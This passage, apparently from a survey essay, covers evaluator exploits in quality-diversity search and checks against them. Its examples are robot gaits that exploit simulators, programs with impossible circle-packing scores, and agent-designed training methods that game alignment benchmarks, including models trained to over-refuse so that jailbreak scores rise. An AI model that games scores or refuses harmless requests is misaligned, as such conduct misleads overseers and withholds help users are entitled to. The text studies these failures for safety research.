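Flageat and Cully's own method, Deep-Grid, evaluates each candidate only once. Each cell holds 50 candidates, and each new one replaces one of them at random, regardless of score. A candidate with a lucky score therefore soon disappears unless its children also score well in the same cell. Deep-Grid misjudged only about 20% of its cells.

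This success didn't carry over to harder tasks. Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022), in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, evolved neural networks with about 20,000 parameters for four simulated walking robots. They measured the percentage of an archive's QD-score, the sum of its scores, that was lost after correction. On three of the four robots, MAP-Elites lost more than every other method except Deep-Grid, whose losses were similar. Testing each candidate ten times reduced the loss on all four. Flageat and colleagues suspect that Deep-Grid failed because networks in the same cell can be very different, so one is a poor guide to another.

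*Extract-QD Framework* (2025) describes a method that spends a quarter of its evaluations on retesting. It removes randomly chosen elites from the archive, tests them again, and puts them back according to all their results so far. The method matched or beat the best rival on each benchmark task. In a separate experiment on three walking robots, adding this retesting to an existing algorithm cut its new candidates per generation from 128 to 96 but improved its corrected archives on every robot.

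Retesting becomes harder to judge when some candidates' scores are noisier than others. Suppose a cell receives 50 cautious gaits whose measured speed varies with a standard deviation of 1, and 50 reckless ones with a standard deviation of 3. The luckiest cautious gait would score about 2.2 above its average, and the luckiest reckless one about 6.7 above. A reckless gait would therefore usually win the cell even if the reckless gaits were four points slower on average. Averaging repeated tests fixes this, but the designer must still choose between a robot that is fast on average and a slower one that behaves the same way every time. The 2024 trade-off study argues that no algorithm can make this choice without being told the user's preference.

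### Are exploits random errors?

A critic could object that this analysis treats exploits as random errors, when a loophole is a fixed flaw in an evaluator. Retesting wouldn't have exposed GenProg's empty list, and the cache policies that kept every token had all lost the same five characters. Errors like these occur in groups with a common cause, so a smooth curve fitted to ordinary errors may describe them poorly.

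Part of this objection rests on a misunderstanding. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, chance determines which candidate the search produces, but the error of a given candidate need not be random. For example, they simulated a system that recommends content to a user, and scored 100,000 versions of it with a measure whose only flaw was one wrong number, which made it underestimate how addictive the content was. The measure's correlation with the true goal was 0.8. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539. The errors appeared to have a heavy tail, even though the one wrong number had caused all of them.

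The objection is right about prediction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that error and goal are probably not independent in deployed systems, in which case most of their theorems don't apply. A designer also can't estimate the tail from ordinary candidates. In the transaction-scheduling task, a designer could not have inferred from the scores of legitimate programs that a program could score more than four times as much by skipping 99% of the work. The probability of an exploit also changes during a search, because children can inherit one.

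Some exploits score no higher than the best honest solutions, because both reach the maximum score, as in the sorting tests. MAP-Elites replaces a cell's elite only when a newcomer scores higher, so if an exploit and an honest solution both had the maximum score and fell in the same cell, whichever arrived first would stay.

The figure of 9.5 exploits in 100 cells is therefore a baseline for independent errors. If an archive contains far more exploits than their discovery rate would produce, they probably descend from a few ancestors. If it contains far fewer, the loophole probably works for only a few kinds of behaviour.

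## Using diversity to detect and reject exploits

An archive that contains exploits can still be safe to use if the designer chooses an elite by something other than its score. This is the main argument for diverse search as a safeguard, and it is strongest when a designer has rejected the top-scoring candidate and needs another. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, so a designer who rejected the first would have found the same exploit in the second. By contrast, in the earlier model with 100 cells and one exploit per 1,000 candidates, about 90 elites do not use an exploit.

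Once an exploit supplies most of the parents, a score-driven search mostly stops improving candidates that don't use exploits, even if it keeps them in a log of everything it tested. An archive keeps improving these candidates in the cells that exploits haven't reached.

An archive lets the designer compare both kinds side by side. It is also small enough for tests that would be impractical to run on every candidate in the search, such as having a person watch a video of each one, which is feasible for 100 videos but not for 10,000.

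### A second test with different flaws

These methods all depend on a second test that doesn't share the score's flaw. For example, a program that returns an empty list will pass any number of sorting tests that check only whether the output is in order, but it will fail a test that compares the output with the correct answer.

Suppose an archive has 90 honest elites and 10 exploits, and every exploit outscores every honest elite. The second test accepts 80% of the honest elites. The table shows the chance that the designer ends up with an exploit.

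| How the designer chooses | The test catches 95% of exploits | The test shares the flaw and catches none |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, ignoring the test | 100% | 100% |
| Highest score among those that pass | 40% | 100% |
| At random among those that pass | 0.7% | 12% |

The 40% is high because the designer considers all ten exploits before any honest elite, and the chance that at least one passes the second test is 1 − 0.95^10. This assumes that the exploits pass or fail independently. If all ten work in the same way, they will probably all pass or all fail, and the risk is closer to 5%. A varied set of exploits is therefore more likely to include one that passes, and a diverse search may produce a more varied set. The designer can avoid most of this risk by no longer using the score to rank the candidates that pass.

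### Ten hardware trials for 8,000 simulated gaits

A good second test is often impractical to run on every candidate. To address this problem in robotics, Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed the transferability approach, which uses a few trials on a real robot to predict which simulated behaviours will also work on it.

*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a test on a four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two numbers. The score was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, gaits evolved purely in simulation averaged 1,294 millimetres in the simulator and 411 millimetres on the robot.

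Only two numbers varied between gaits, so the researchers could map nearly everything the search might find. They ran 5,500 gaits in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot. The simulator's map had four main peaks, but the robot's had only one important peak, and the high-scoring areas of the two maps overlapped in just one small region. The researchers attribute this mostly to how the simulator handled slipping feet and unstable movement. A gait on a peak that appears only in the simulator is much like a simulator exploit.

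The search works as follows:

1. Evolve a population of 40 gaits in the simulator for 200 generations.
2. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the others on the real robot, and measure how far its path departs from the simulated one.
3. Use these measurements to predict the mismatch for every other gait.
4. Select gaits for two objectives, a long simulated distance and a small predicted mismatch.
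5. At the end, return the gait with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted match with reality is good enough.

Step 3 predicts a gait's mismatch by averaging the mismatches of the tested gaits, giving more weight to similar ones. Similarity depends on the gaits' simulated distance, average body height and final heading. For example, suppose a gait is one unit away from a tested gait with a mismatch of 10 and three units away from another with a mismatch of 90. If weight is inversely proportional to how far away a tested gait is, the predicted mismatch is 30.

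Diversity matters in step 2 because ten trials of nearly identical gaits would show only whether the simulator was reliable for one small region of gaits. The two objectives also keep a range of gaits in the population, from fast but doubtful ones to slower ones that the simulator models well.

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013), which uses the approach to collect many gaits, reports that the resulting four-legged gait covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres on the robot. The search reduced the simulated distance by 8% but multiplied the real distance by 2.7.

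Mouret and colleagues compared the transferability approach with several alternatives, using at least ten runs of each. The alternatives included evolving gaits directly on the robot with 20 trials, adjusting a simulated winner on the robot, and using a few trials to predict real distance instead of mismatch. The transferability approach produced the best real gaits overall, but it didn't find the single best one, which covered about 1.5 metres. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of choosing unusual gaits for the trials.

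The researchers argue that the mismatch between simulation and reality is easier to predict than the distance a robot will really cover, because simple rules can often detect the mismatch. In many simulators, robots sometimes shoot unrealistically into the air when they hit the ground, and body height alone identifies these cases. Predicting the real distance amounts to building a new simulator from a handful of trials.

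Ten trials may not be enough for a harder task. This robot had many good gaits and only two numbers to optimise, while the six-legged robot's gaits had 36. That robot's designers also used hardware trials after the search instead of during it. The method rejects only exploits that depend on the simulator, so it wouldn't reject Peter Krčah's tall creatures, which "jumped" by falling over.

This approach can also reject good gaits, because the search avoids a gait that works well on the robot if the simulator misjudges it. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020), a review that covers the approach, says that the model's accuracy still limits the design process.

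### An agent that inspects every program

In program search, a second test can take little enough compute to run on every candidate. In Vesper, a system by Ishibashi and colleagues, a separate language-model agent reads each program's code after scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Flagged programs can't become parents. Vesper keeps its population diverse with five islands and has no MAP-Elites grid.

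The task was to place 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. All the checks used gpt-5.1-codex-mini, while the agents that wrote the programs used either that model or the more capable gpt-5.2-codex. Some of these agents could also read a database of earlier attempts. Each setting had two runs with a budget of 40 million tokens.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs flagged | Best valid score with checking | Best valid score without |
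|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The clearest benefit of checking was that the top-scoring program was valid. Without checking, the top recorded score for gpt-5.2-codex exceeded 10 billion, which is impossible. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, so their radii can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88.

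Checking didn't lead to better valid solutions. For gpt-5.2-codex, the best valid scores that Ishibashi and colleagues list are equal in one comparison and lower with checking in the other, although they write that checking improved its results. Checking also used tokens. Without the database, gpt-5.2-codex produced 338 programs per run with checking and 452 without checking.

The unchecked runs did surprisingly well, given that an exploit ranked top on an island would have supplied about 70% of that island's parents. Perhaps the search had already found its best valid program, or other islands were still free of exploits.

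The researchers don't give the checking agent's error rates. In the runs without the database, it flagged 26 of 338 programs on average. These could all have been exploits, but an agent that caught 10 real exploits and wrongly flagged 5% of the other programs would also have flagged about 26. The number of exploits it missed is also unknown.

A simpler check would have caught the most extreme exploits. The researchers discarded every score above 3 when they cleaned up the unchecked results, and an evaluator could apply the same rule during the search. An agent is more useful against exploits with believable scores, but the researchers don't report how many of the flagged programs had such scores. Because the agent reads the code, it needn't share the evaluator's flaw, but it may have other weaknesses, like the ACES labelling model, which relied on misleading comments.

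### Requiring surprising proposals

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether forcing a search to be original changes what it finds. Teams of five agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small language models out of one fault at a time, such as sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score, and could read the other agents' results before trying again. The score usually combined three to five public benchmarks.

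In a related experiment, three teams tried to make a model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers), and each team's score came from a single benchmark. A model can do well on such a benchmark by refusing nearly everything, so the researchers also measured how often it answered harmless requests. On one benchmark, the methods that failed this second test closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29% for those that passed. Selecting by score alone would have favoured the methods that made models refuse too much.

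A method could still pass the second test without being generally useful. When the researchers tried each team's winner on other jailbreak benchmarks, the average change from the untrained model was close to zero. The second test detected excessive refusal but not methods that worked on only one benchmark.

The originality experiment covered sycophancy and power seeking (here, taking harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage). Without a filter, the agents mostly tried variations of one approach to each fault. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. With the filter, a proposal went ahead only if another model, Claude Sonnet 5, searched the web and rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise. Agents could resubmit any number of times. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking.

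The researchers then ran Petri, a separate audit in which a language model converses with the trained model and tries to provoke the fault.

| Filtered method compared with the unfiltered one | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Higher | About the same |
| Petri audit | Less safe, and barely better than the untrained model | Much safer |

Petri's results therefore conflicted with the benchmark scores in both cases. For sycophancy, the filter raised the benchmark score while making the result worse in the Petri audit. But there was only one filtered run per fault, which is too few to show whether requiring originality usually increases or reduces gaming.

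This example illustrates why alternatives are valuable. A designer with both methods for each fault could use Petri's ratings to choose the unfiltered one for sycophancy and the filtered one for power seeking. The benchmarks would have favoured the wrong method for sycophancy and given almost no guidance for power seeking. But once the designer has used Petri's ratings to choose a method, its rating of that method is no longer an independent measurement, and an unbiased estimate would require fresh audits or another test.

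Another result suggests that choosing this way may have little downside. The researchers used Petri to test four methods at different points in the score ranking for deception. On a scale where lower is safer, the method near the bottom of the ranking received 8.1, the one near the middle 5.4 and the top one 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes, the middle method received 2.5 and the top one 2.1. If this pattern holds generally, a designer can look well below the top score for a safer method, but four methods per fault are too few to establish that it does.

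Alternatives can disappear during a search even when it starts from varied ideas. In a separate jailbreak experiment, giving five agents five different human ideas to start from made their early proposals more varied than giving them all the same idea. But the difference had disappeared after about 20 methods, and the teams still converged on one family of methods.

Diversity also doesn't make up for a judge that is easy to exploit. In the first version of Rainbow Teaming, the archive filled with prompts that exploited the judge.

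### Creativity and control

Some researchers doubt that testing the results is enough when a search has no fixed goal and keeps producing new kinds of candidates. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) that such open-ended search creates a tension between creativity and control.

They first argue that the designer influences the outcome of an open-ended search indirectly. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, whereas the designer of an open-ended search rewards something like novelty or survival and hopes that useful results will follow. Small changes early on can have large effects much later, which makes the results hard to predict. If the search produces agents that learn, those agents may also develop drives that match neither the reward nor the designer's goal. Human hunger evolved because eating helped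 people survive, but it now contributes to obesity. Tighter restrictions might prevent bad results, but they could also prevent the discoveries that open-ended search is meant to produce.

Ecoffet and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive on whether control is possible, and they offer few confident recommendations. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, which suggests that selection can reshape the products of evolution quite quickly. But people released cane toads in Australia to solve one problem, and the toads caused widespread ecological damage without solving it.

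The argument is weaker for MAP-Elites with a fixed score and fixed cells, because the designer still decides what counts as good and which differences matter, and stronger for systems that also invent their own tasks or environments.

One of their proposed benchmarks shows a limit of rejecting exploits after the fact. It requires a search to fill a chosen set of MAP-Elites cells with good solutions without ever discovering a high-scoring solution in a forbidden set. Vesper's checking agent couldn't guarantee this, because it checks a program only after the evaluator has run it. That delay is harmless if the program runs in a secure environment, but the check may come too late if a candidate can damage a real robot. The transferability approach could add to this risk, since the most unusual gait in the population may be one of the more dangerous to try.

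*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) accepts the trade-off and adds that the designer has to keep updating the guidance, because constraints that worked early in a search may stop working later. Likewise, a second test that catches every exploit in the current archive may miss new kinds that appear as the search continues.

Dharna and colleagues, who include Clune and Lehman, are more hopeful. They argue that well-chosen objectives, rigorous verification and human judgment can direct the same creativity towards scientific discovery. In one of their examples, software proposed physics experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. This case favours diverse search because a laboratory can test a proposed experiment without relying on the software's score. For goals such as making a language model less sycophantic, researchers usually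 have to check the result with another proxy.
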